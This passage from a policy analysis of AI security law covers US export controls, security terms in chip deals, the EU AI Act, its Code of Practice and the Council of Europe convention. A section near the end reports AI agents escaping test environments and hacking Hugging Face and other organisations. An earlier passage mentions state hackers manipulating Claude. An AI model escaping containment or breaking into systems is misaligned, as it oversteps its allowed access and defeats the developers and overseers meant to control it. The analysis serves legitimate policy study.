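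It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Handing over a model's weights would probably count as a release, but a customer who sends a question and receives an answer never sees the weights or the code. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access. As Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the bill would hardly have been needed if the law already covered such access.

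The government could answer that distillation makes access equivalent to release, because a rival can recover some of a model's abilities from enough of its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejects this by comparing a model with ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer executes, even though a skilled engineer can, with much effort, reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. By the same reasoning, a model's answer should not count as a release just because it could be used for distillation. This argument is persuasive for ordinary users, but less so for a company that sends millions of questions to train a competing model.

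Rozenshtein considered a narrower theory, in which a particular answer could be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a cyberweapon. Under that theory, the government would have had to explain why it also needed to block every other answer. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the court little to decide.

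The power remains useful to the government even if its legal basis is weak. S&P Global reported that Kessler was asked how officials could make the next developer cooperate with the voluntary reviews under Executive Order 14409. He replied that developers had now seen that his office could restrict a model's spread if they ignored the order's process. Few companies would want to keep a product off the market for months while waiting for a judge to rule in their favor.

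### The earlier attempt to control weights

The Biden administration had tried a more conventional approach in January 2025. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion rule, placed export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A common estimate of training computation is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data, so a model with a trillion weights would pass the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. A licence requirement for weights fits export law fairly well, because exporting them involves sending a file to another country or giving a foreigner a copy.

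The rule also divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies received preferential access to chips, countries under an American arms embargo faced near-total restriction, and the rest faced caps on imports of computing power. From January 2026, data centres would have had to meet baseline security obligations to get a general authorisation to receive chips, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* described the rule as offering access to the best models and large clusters of chips to those willing to accept safety and security measures.

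The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The administration stopped enforcing the rule at that point but did not formally repeal most of it until November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) shows. Many accounts wrongly treat the announcement as the repeal. The repeal removed the entry for model weights, so American export rules no longer list a frontier model's weights as a controlled item, although BIS could still try to restrict a particular model by letter.

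### Security terms in chip and data-centre deals

After the rule ended, the United States still traded access for security in separate deals. In May 2025 it agreed on a partnership with the United Arab Emirates that includes a five-gigawatt AI campus. According to a White House summary, the UAE committed to bringing its national security regulations closer to American ones and to preventing the diversion of American technology. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) adds that the UAE accepted limits on cooperation with China, and describes Saudi Arabia's arrangement as following the same template.

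The more specific obligations seem to fall on companies. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia each to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, on condition that they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department did not publish those requirements, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include guards, staff vetting or protection for model weights. The companies are also not clearly separate from their states, since the UAE's national security adviser chairs G42 and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up Humain.

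Pax Silica, a partnership that the US State Department launched in December 2025, covers the AI supply chain from minerals to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Britain were among the early signatories, and the UAE and Qatar joined in January 2026. Members declare that they will protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure from access or control by countries of concern. The declaration is public but not legally binding, and it provides for no inspections.

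BIS has published more detailed terms for sales to China itself. Its January rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), changed how the bureau reviews applications to sell certain chips there. The buyer has to check its customers and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. An independent laboratory has to test every shipment before it leaves the United States to confirm that the chips are no more capable than the application stated. The applicant must also list remote users connected with any of eight jurisdictions, including China, Russia and Iran.

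The November 2026 rule applies similar reasoning to data centres in other countries. Chinese companies could not freely import the best American chips, but they could rent them in places such as Malaysia. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions in this way, and that the Treasury and the National Security Council drafted it. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who had never seen another body write a BIS rule.

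An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is a total processing performance of 12 million, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800, so about 760 H100s reach the threshold.

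At 40% of their top speed, that many chips would need more than ten years to carry out 10^26 operations, while a cluster of 100,000 would need about a month. The threshold is therefore far below what a company needs to train a frontier model from scratch, and it can also affect smaller training runs and services for customers. BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that work together as one, so a company can't avoid the rule by dividing a linked cluster between two buildings. It may still be able to rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected operators.

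Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that the rule also requires licences for chip sales to five more countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand), with an exception for qualifying American companies operating there. Singapore is included even though it signed the Pax Silica declaration, so signing evidently does not guarantee easier access to chips.

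| Arrangement | Main security terms | Who has to comply | What is unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–UAE partnership, May 2025 | Closer national security rules, no diversion of US technology | The Emirati state | Detailed terms |
| Approvals for G42 and Humain, November 2025 | Security and reporting requirements | The two companies | The requirements themselves |
| Pax Silica, December 2025 | Protection of sensitive technology from countries of concern | Member states, by political promise only | Nothing in the declaration itself |
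| Chip sales to China, January 2026 | Customer checks, screening of remote users, laboratory tests | Exporters and buyers | Individual licences |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | A licence to supply data centres that give Chinese companies significant computing power | Exporters, resellers and data-centre operators | Individual licences |

The published terms mostly concern who may use the chips. They matter to a foreign state that wants a data centre, but they give an AI company little assurance that weights stored there are safe from spies. The unpublished terms may offer more assurance, but a data centre's customers and neighbouring governments have no way to find out. BIS, by contrast, can demand reports and refuse the next shipment.

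### Dependence as a security exposure

These conditions make access to American AI partly a reward for alignment with the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski, two academics at the University of Surrey, argue that dependence on American AI is a danger to national security. Frontier models are becoming useful for defending hospitals, banks and power grids, but the producing country's government can withdraw them without notice. Attackers are unlikely to lose their tools at the same time, because they can run open-weight models or abuse ordinary accounts. In 2025, for example, a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Claude into doing most of the work in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. A country could therefore face attackers with near-frontier AI after its defenders had lost access to it.

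Building a national frontier model would remove the dependence, but Woodward and Rogoyski consider this unrealistic for almost every state. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity, while Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer uses about 5 megawatts. The cost of a leading training run has also grown by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, so a government that caught up would have to keep spending more to keep pace.

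They recommend instead that states secure the ability to run models, which costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. A government would store the weights of an open model, keep enough chips at home to run it and regularly practise switching to it. The weights alone are not enough, since K3's developer recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators. Operators of critical infrastructure should also use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries. If two suppliers each have a 10% chance of cutting a country off in a given year, the chance of losing both is 1% when their decisions are independent, but it could be as high as 10% when both answer to the same government.

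For most countries, a second source of models means China, which could also restrict access to its models. In July, Washington was also reported to be considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want governments to hold the weights themselves, share facilities with their neighbours and train people to test and operate the models. They also want producers to promise to publish criteria for restrictions, consult before imposing them and make exceptions for allies.

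The fallback would be noticeably weaker in cyber defence. In a British and American government test in July, K3 scored 32% on an exploit-development benchmark. It never achieved the most serious outcome in 41 tasks, whereas the best closed models did so in about 20. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have had their full advantage. Much defensive work, such as sorting security logs and deciding which patches to install first, does not require the best model.

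Some critics think export controls on models will fail, as American controls on encryption did in the 1990s, so dependence is harmless. Graylin and Rosenwasser make the first part of this argument, that the United States cannot stop the spread of frontier AI through export controls. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that even a failing control can lock a country out for months or years while models improve rapidly. They accept that AI's cyber abilities may level off and would welcome it, but think it unwise to plan on it. They also concede that June 2026 is a single case and might be an aberration, but think governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown it works.

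Their case is stronger as a warning about the future than as a description of present danger. They acknowledge that most successful intrusions still exploit unpatched software and weak passwords, and that a country with little money would get more protection from fixing these than from training models. Storing an open-weight model is a fairly cheap precaution, though, and would also help if a supplier went bankrupt or had an outage.

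### The case for the producer's control

The producing state can reply that being able to revoke access makes a model safer. If users find a way to make a hosted model write working cyberweapons, the developer can switch it off and repair it, which is impossible once copies of the weights are in data centres around the world. The country where the developer is based is usually the only one that can compel it to act within hours. A promise never to cut off allies would weaken that power in an emergency, and foreign intelligence services could use accounts in allied countries. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had himself argued days before the letter that the government should be able to block the release of models that outside testing found unacceptably dangerous.

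Kessler defended the informal process too, telling Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". A public rule takes months to write and may reveal to attackers which weakness the government fears. The June letter also got results. Within 18 days, Anthropic had a better filter and had promised closer cooperation. Anthropic might have done both without losing its customers, but Sacks's account of a refusal, if accurate, suggests that officials had asked first.

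This is a good argument for having an emergency power, but a weaker one for the way officials used it. The order also took a defensive tool away from people with no connection to Chinese or Russian intelligence. CEPA, a think tank specialising in transatlantic relations, argued that the order hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, attributed the shutdown partly to officials' lack of proportionate remedies when they find a problem. For example, officials could have required Anthropic to block the reported technique within a few days and ordered a general shutdown only if the company failed to do so.

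Using the power often would also make it less valuable. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the United States once deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal and kept the ability to deny access to it in a crisis. Europe, an ally, responded by paying for its own satellite system, Galileo. A frontier model is harder to replace than a satellite signal, but foreign customers who expect another shutdown have a reason to move some of their work to open-weight models, which the US government can't switch off.

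Exempting defenders in allied countries would reduce the damage from an export order while preserving the government's power to issue one. Officials drew up a list of trusted users in two weeks for the exemptions of 26 June, although everyone on it was American. They could prepare a list of allied hospitals, power companies and cybersecurity agencies in advance, and Anthropic would need a way to verify those users before the next order.

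## The EU AI Act's cybersecurity duties

Countries that depend on foreign AI can still set conditions for its sale. The European Union does so through its AI Act, a 2024 regulation that binds companies offering AI in any of the 27 member states, wherever those companies are based. The Act contains the most detailed binding rules on AI security that apply across several countries. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models, and the Commission can fine developers. But the central duty for frontier models is only to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that its developer is still testing.

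### High-risk systems

Article 15 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout the system's lifecycle. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Some high-risk systems are products, or safety components of products, that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices and machinery. Others help to make decisions in sensitive areas such as education, employment and law enforcement.

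The system must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change how it works by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to the types of attack the article lists. A program that screens job applications could face each of them. In data poisoning, an attacker adds doctored applications to the training data so that the program learns to favour a certain phrase. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the model or with a ready-made component inside it. An adversarial input could be a CV that an applicant formats so that the program misjudges it, without any change to the model. A confidentiality attack could recover past applicants' personal details from the program.

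The article refers to third parties, which seems to leave out employees who misuse their legitimate access. RAND's scale includes such employees from SL3 upwards.

Article 15 does not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), an amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. Providers still have security duties under EU laws on medical devices, personal data and essential services, but those laws were not designed around poisoned training data.

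### How secure is secure enough

Article 15 is unclear to providers on many points. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares its terms with those used in machine-learning research. Researchers know the listed attacks well, but "model flaws", also listed, has no established meaning. It could cover ordinary programming errors or only weaknesses that an attacker can exploit. Nolte and colleagues prefer the second reading.

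They also criticise the Act for treating accidental failures as a matter of robustness and deliberate attacks as a matter of cybersecurity. Under this distinction, a diagnostic system lacks robustness if it errs because a hospital has bought a new X-ray machine, but lacks cybersecurity if it errs because someone has altered the images. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 counts both accidents and attacks as cyber threats, yet a certificate under that law can serve as evidence of compliance with Article 15. A provider therefore cannot be sure that "cybersecurity" has the same meaning in both laws.

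The distinction matters because a system must be "as resilient as possible" against errors but only "resilient" against attacks. Nolte and colleagues suggest that the requirement for attacks is weaker because a provider has less control over attackers than over its own system, which seems a fair reason not to demand perfect security. But an engineer who sees a wrong output often cannot tell at first whether an accident or an attack caused it, so in practice the provider needs defences that work for both.

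Article 15 also requires organisational measures, such as staff training and rules on who may change a model, for robustness but mentions only technical solutions for cybersecurity. EU data-protection and network-security laws require both. Many of the protections at RAND's middle levels are organisational, including background checks and approval by two people. Companies that use a high-risk system must take organisational measures to follow its instructions, but this only partly fills the gap.

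The Act also sets no standard measure of compliance, and Article 15 leaves the choice of metric to the provider. Researchers often measure robustness by how far a model's accuracy falls when they disturb its inputs, but the result depends on how they define accuracy. Suppose an attacker alters some of 1,000 medical scans, 50 of which show a tumour. Before the attack, the system finds 45 of the tumours and correctly clears 940 of the 950 healthy patients, so its accuracy is 98.5%. Afterwards it finds only 25 tumours, and its accuracy is 96.5%. The provider could report a loss of two percentage points, although the share of tumours found has dropped from 90% to 50%.

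Technical standards should eventually settle such questions. A provider that follows a Commission-approved standard is presumed to comply with the Act. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver the standards, including one on cybersecurity, by 30 April 2025. They missed that date, and the delay was one of the main arguments for postponing the rules. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Article 15. Its July announcement listed draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, but none on how secure those systems must be.

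### Frontier models and their data centres

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, its category for the most capable models. It presumes a model is in this category if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the withdrawn American rule on exporting weights. Under Article 55, providers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure.

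The article does not list the threats, but *Recital 115* mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, model theft and the circumvention of safeguards. Recitals explain a law without creating duties, though EU courts give them considerable weight. This one suggests securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets" with digital and physical access controls. Its concerns are much closer to RAND's than Article 15's are.

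| | High-risk systems (Article 15) | General-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Required level of cybersecurity | "Appropriate" | "Adequate" |
| Main threats | Poisoning, adversarial inputs, attacks on confidentiality | Theft, leaks, unauthorised access, circumvention of safeguards |
| Robustness against accidents | Required | No explicit duty |
| Physical infrastructure | Not mentioned in the article | Covered |
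| Duty applies from | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025 |
| Main regulator | National authorities | AI Office |

The difference between "adequate" and "appropriate" probably has no legal effect, because the French, German, Spanish and Italian versions each use a single word for both terms, and every language version has equal legal force. In English, "adequate" may sound less demanding, and Nolte and colleagues see a possible reason for a lower standard for general-purpose models, which have so many uses that their providers cannot easily foresee every threat. The harder problem is that neither word indicates which attackers a company must be able to stop.

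### The Code of Practice

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), drafted by independent experts, gives frontier developers a way to meet these duties. Signatories must write down a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers they intend to stop, including outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". They must also consider their models' current and likely future capabilities.

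The first two groups correspond roughly to RAND's SL3, which a March 2025 draft had made an explicit minimum. The final version mentions the RAND study only as an example of guidance that a developer can compare its measures with. It does not name foreign intelligence services, so a developer must plan for them only if it expects them to be a threat. A leading American company could hardly claim not to expect this after former officials told Congress that spies were targeting AI laboratories. But even a company that includes states in its security goal can decide how large a state operation to prepare for, and SL4 and SL5 differ in the size of that operation.

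An appendix to the Code lists the measures. Developers keep a register of every place that holds unreleased weights, encrypt the stored files and restrict entry to data centres. They limit how fast data can leave through programs that read the weights, check the backgrounds of staff who could obtain access, and confine models so they cannot copy themselves out. The appendix also lists confidential computing, which RAND reserves for SL4, but calls for it only "as appropriate". For frontier models, the Code thus supplies the organisational measures that Article 15 omits. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and may phase measures in as its models become more capable.

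The security commitment does not apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one open-weight model. This follows RAND's argument that there is little point in guarding what anyone can download. If open-weight models trail the frontier by about six months, a company could drop these protections for each model after roughly that time. The Code does not explain how to compare a model that is worse at most tasks but better at hacking, and a company that counts such a model as inferior could leave a dangerous model unprotected. The exemption is in the Code but not in Article 55, so relying on it carries some legal risk.

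### What signing changes

About two dozen companies signed the Code in the summer of 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories. In July 2026 the Commission named more than 180 organisations that had signed a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.

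Article 55 binds developers whether or not they sign the Code. Signatories can show compliance by following the Code, which reduces their paperwork and makes their legal position more certain. But the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office could still find a signatory's protection inadequate. Companies that did not sign have to justify their own approach.

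By the time a signatory puts a model on the market, it must also give the AI Office a report describing its Security Goal, its security measures and any outside security reviews. It must normally update the report at least every six months for its most capable models. The office still has to rely largely on the company's own description. The June directives give American agencies no right to such reports.

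The Code lets a signatory redact passages where national security law requires it. An American laboratory that accepted classified help from the NSA might therefore have to omit descriptions of some of its strongest protections from the report. As with the American reviews, collecting these reports in one office creates a target for spies, though the Act requires officials to protect the information they receive.

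The Code also gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which can include the theft of a model's weights. Lohn suggested a similar reporting duty for American companies. But the reports under the Code go to the authorities, so a lack of public news about thefts would still be little evidence that none had happened.

### Military and research exclusions

The Act does not apply to AI systems that companies sell or governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as the law firm Bird & Bird explains in its guide. A European army therefore has no duty under the Act to protect such systems from spies, though national rules may impose one. The Act still covers a model that a company sells to both the public and the army. American policy is almost the reverse, since the June memorandum gives orders to national security agencies and leaves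 most private developers free to decline help.

The Act also excludes AI developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service. These exclusions are meant to support innovation and respect the freedom of science (Recital 25).

These exclusions matter for security because a laboratory's unreleased models may be the ones most worth stealing. Many companies use such models internally for months, for example to write code for the next model. *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that this use generally brings a model within the Act. On this reading, the testing exclusion ends when a developer starts using the model for its work, even if only its own staff have access, and the science exclusion does not apply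 if that work serves a future product. The paper compares the science exclusion with EU chemicals law, where scientific research means controlled experiments on a laboratory scale.

The law refers to "placing on the market" general-purpose models, not to putting them into service, so a developer could argue that internal use is not covered. Apollo Research responds by citing Recital 97, under which a model is considered on the market once its developer builds it into a system that is in service. But the recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A laboratory could argue that this exception covers its research, and Apollo Research accepts that the question remains open.

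Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run. This suggests that a company should protect a model before selling it in Europe, but guidelines cannot override the Act's exclusions. A company that never offered its best model in Europe would have an even stronger argument that the AI Office had no authority over the model's security.

### Agents that left their test environments

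In July 2026 an AI agent at OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. The agent ran on two OpenAI models, and OpenAI called the intrusion unprecedented, according to Tech Policy Press. Such a platform is a sensitive target because tampering with a model there could affect everyone who downloads it.

Similar disclosures followed. Anthropic announced on 31 July that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, Fortune (2026) reported. In September Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a security test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

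American agencies would call these control incidents. The duty to protect a model from theft and sabotage fits them poorly, so the Commission could more easily rely on the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, which it says include loss of control and offensive hacking.

The duty to report serious incidents may also apply. Herbosch (2026) concluded in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's incident was reportable, but warned that future ones might not be. The Act's definition of a serious incident requires a grave consequence, such as serious harm to health or property, or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. If an agent entered a company's network and left without causing such a consequence, the incident might not meet the definition, even though the developer had lost control of the agent just as OpenAI had.

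### The Commission's inquiries

The AI Office began enforcing the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can require documents, evaluate a model, and demand changes or the model's withdrawal from the EU market. An implementing regulation followed on 10 August. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation governs how companies give evaluators access to a model, how the Commission chooses independent experts, and how companies can respond to preliminary findings.

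Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported that by late August the Commission had sent questions to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, its first regulatory move under the Act. The Commission did not name the companies. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them.

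In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's intrusions. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), the office requested information about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Among other things, it asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific advisers on 9 October. They warned that leading laboratories were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might go unreported.

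Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's public position on 6 December was that it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. It has not found that either company broke the law.

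The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to companies with sales above €500 million. Such a fine can make a safeguard worth buying. The $100 million safeguard that the hypothetical firm declined would pay for itself if a theft cost the firm $2 billion instead of $1 billion. A fine could add the extra $1 billion, but only if the firm had annual sales of at least $33 billion and was certain to receive the maximum fine after a theft. The Commission can also act before a theft, because inadequate protection is itself a breach of Article 55.

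A shortage of staff may limit enforcement more than the law does. According to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, the enforcement unit had 36 people when its powers began. That is about one for each company that received questions in August. Fortune reported that the AI Office was adding 38. Few of them are likely to have defended a network against a foreign intelligence service.

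The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their incidents. If it tried to fine either company for what happened before August 2026, the company could also object that the penalty was retroactive. The Commission would have a stronger case for fining failures that continued into that month or incomplete answers to its questions.

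### Does the Act cover an escape?

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He said its drafters had not foreseen agents escaping from tests, and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat such an agent as having gone into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) covers the dispute in more detail.

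An unnamed Commission official agreed that the AI Office would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the intrusion also affected customers in the EU.

The comparison explains why Europeans have an interest in the matter, but it does not show that the Act covers it. The exclusion depends on whether the developer has put a model on the market or into service, not on whether the model has caused harm in Europe. The exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape hardly fits that definition.

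The Commission would have a stronger case if either of the models behind OpenAI's agent was already on sale in the EU. A company has to keep assessing the risks of a model it sells, and it would be hard to justify leaving out what the model did in a test. Officials may also argue that poor containment shows the company failed to assess risks properly, in a way that affects its released models. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

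Other laws apply even if Scannell is right. A non-profit organisation has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion under California's computer-crime law, and OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. A court case can compensate a victim or punish a company, but only after the damage is done. The Commission's interpretation has the same weakness, because if the Act applies to a model in testing only once it has escaped, the AI Office cannot order the developer to fix a weak test environment beforehand.

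## The Council of Europe convention on AI

In September 2024 the Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the first legally binding international treaty on AI for signature. Unlike the EU's AI Act, which binds companies, the treaty binds the governments that join it. It is a framework convention meant to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it requires very little AI security. The word "security" occurs only twice in the English text, once among the things that a government's measures "could include" and once in an exemption for national security. No article mentions model weights, theft or foreign intelligence services.

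The Council of Europe's members negotiated the text with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. Their legal systems differ widely, so they agreed on general principles and left each government to choose its own measures. The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) discusses security in more detail. But the report is not an authoritative interpretation, so a state can decline its suggestions without breaking the treaty.

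### How much choice the wording leaves

The strength of a treaty duty depends heavily on its verb. The table lists the operative words of the articles most relevant to security.

| Article | Operative words | What a state has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 8, transparency and oversight | "shall adopt or maintain measures to ensure" | Have adequate requirements, suited to the context and the risk |
| 11, privacy and personal data | "shall adopt or maintain measures to ensure" | Protect personal data, through existing laws if they are good enough |
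| 12, reliability | "shall take, as appropriate, measures to promote" | Encourage reliable AI, with or without security requirements |
| 13, safe innovation | "is called upon to enable, as appropriate" | Nothing strictly; it is invited to allow supervised testing |
| 16, risk and impact management | "shall [...] adopt or maintain measures" | Manage the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
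| 26, national oversight | "shall establish or designate" | Give at least one independent body the means to oversee compliance |

The phrase "adopt or maintain" allows a government to rely on laws it already has.

Article 12 comes closest to a duty to secure AI, but a state can do little and still comply. It need only act "as appropriate", it must promote reliability but not necessarily achieve it, and it may leave security out of its measures. A government that published a voluntary quality guide for chatbots could argue that it had done enough. The AI Act at least requires an "appropriate" or "adequate" level of protection.

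In its commentary on Article 12, the Council of Europe counts robustness, data integrity and cybersecurity as parts of reliability. It wants AI systems to be "secure and safe by design", with security as a core requirement throughout their lifecycle. A country that wrote this into law would have to deal with poisoned training data and stolen personal records. But the Council does not name any attackers or set a level of protection, so a developer could not tell from the commentary whether to prepare for a criminal gang or an intelligence service.

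Article 13 concerns "controlled environments" for testing AI under official supervision. The drafters were thinking mainly of regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a product while a regulator supervises and clarifies how the rules apply. They also mention special guidance and "no-action letters", in which a regulator explains how it will treat a new product. A government could provide any of these without requiring AI to be tested on isolated computers, although "controlled environments" may sound like containment after the escapes of AI agents in 2026.

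The duties in Article 16 are firmer. A state's measures must apply throughout a system's lifecycle and include monitoring and written records. They must also require testing before first use and after significant changes, though only "where appropriate". Each state must assess whether any uses of AI need a ban or a moratorium.

Article 16 deals with the risks that AI poses to people, so it covers an attack on an AI system only to the extent that the attack affects them. The state has to address the risk that an attacker poisons the data behind a program that awards welfare benefits and causes it to reject claimants from one ethnic group. A threat to anyone's rights is much harder to show when a foreign intelligence service copies a research model and runs it secretly, even if the strategic loss is large.

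The commentary on other articles also addresses security. It includes attacks that manipulate a system among the causes of unlawful bias, and it mentions cybersecurity as a defence against foreign interference in elections. Where AI decisions affect human rights, it recommends operating limits that the system cannot override. It also says that governments must balance transparency against trade secrets and national security, so Article 8 does not oblige a company to publish its weights or describe its defences.

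### Private developers

Private companies own most frontier models, and the convention leaves governments even more choice in how they deal with these companies. A state must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as contractors that run a public service. For all other companies, the state must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It can do this by applying the convention's principles to them directly or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each state announces its choice in a declaration, which it can amend at any time.

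According to the Council of Europe, appropriate measures can include voluntary ones, so a government could meet a binding obligation by setting up a programme that no company has to join. The United States, for example, might cite its voluntary review of frontier models under Executive Order 14409, although officials designed that review to measure the models' hacking ability, not their effects on human rights. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova traces the treaty's approach to public and private actors to the context in which states negotiated it.

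### National security, defence and research

Under Article 3(2), a state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests, but it may do so. This exemption also covers private companies engaged in such activities. It assumes that the activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. The exemption extends only as far as an activity concerns national security, so the convention still applies to the civilian uses of a system that also has security uses. The convention also applies to ordinary police work unless national security is at stake.

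Article 3(4) unconditionally excludes "matters relating to national defence" from the convention. This wording comes from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work. Armies that use AI must still obey other international law.

Article 3(3) exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing has "the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". The table applies these rules to different uses of one frontier model.

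| Use of the model | Does the convention apply? |
|---|---|
| A welfare office assesses claims with it | Yes |
| A bank assesses loan applications with it | Yes, but the state chooses how to address the risks |
| An intelligence agency hunts foreign spies with it | Only if the state chooses to apply the convention |
| An army plans operations with it | No |
| The developer is still testing it | Only if the tests could interfere with rights, democracy or the rule of law |

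The systems that governments most want to protect can therefore fall outside the treaty. The military and intelligence systems covered by the American memorandum of June 2026 would be excluded or exempt, and so would many unreleased research models. A government could also argue that keeping spies out of a private laboratory is a national security activity. The convention does not define national security interests, and it gives no court the power to decide whether a state has interpreted the term too broadly. A state may still protect all these systems, but the convention does not oblige it to.

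The convention's research exemption is narrower than it first appears, because it depends on what a test could do. The AI Act's exclusion for testing depends instead on whether a model is on the market or in service. If a laboratory gave internet access to an agent that is good at hacking, the test might well have the potential to interfere with people's privacy, and under the convention the state would have to address that risk before anything escaped. Parties must also exchange information, "as appropriate", about risks that arise in research. Research is one of the few areas in which the convention may go further than EU law, although its duties fall on states and are far less detailed.

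### A treaty about rights

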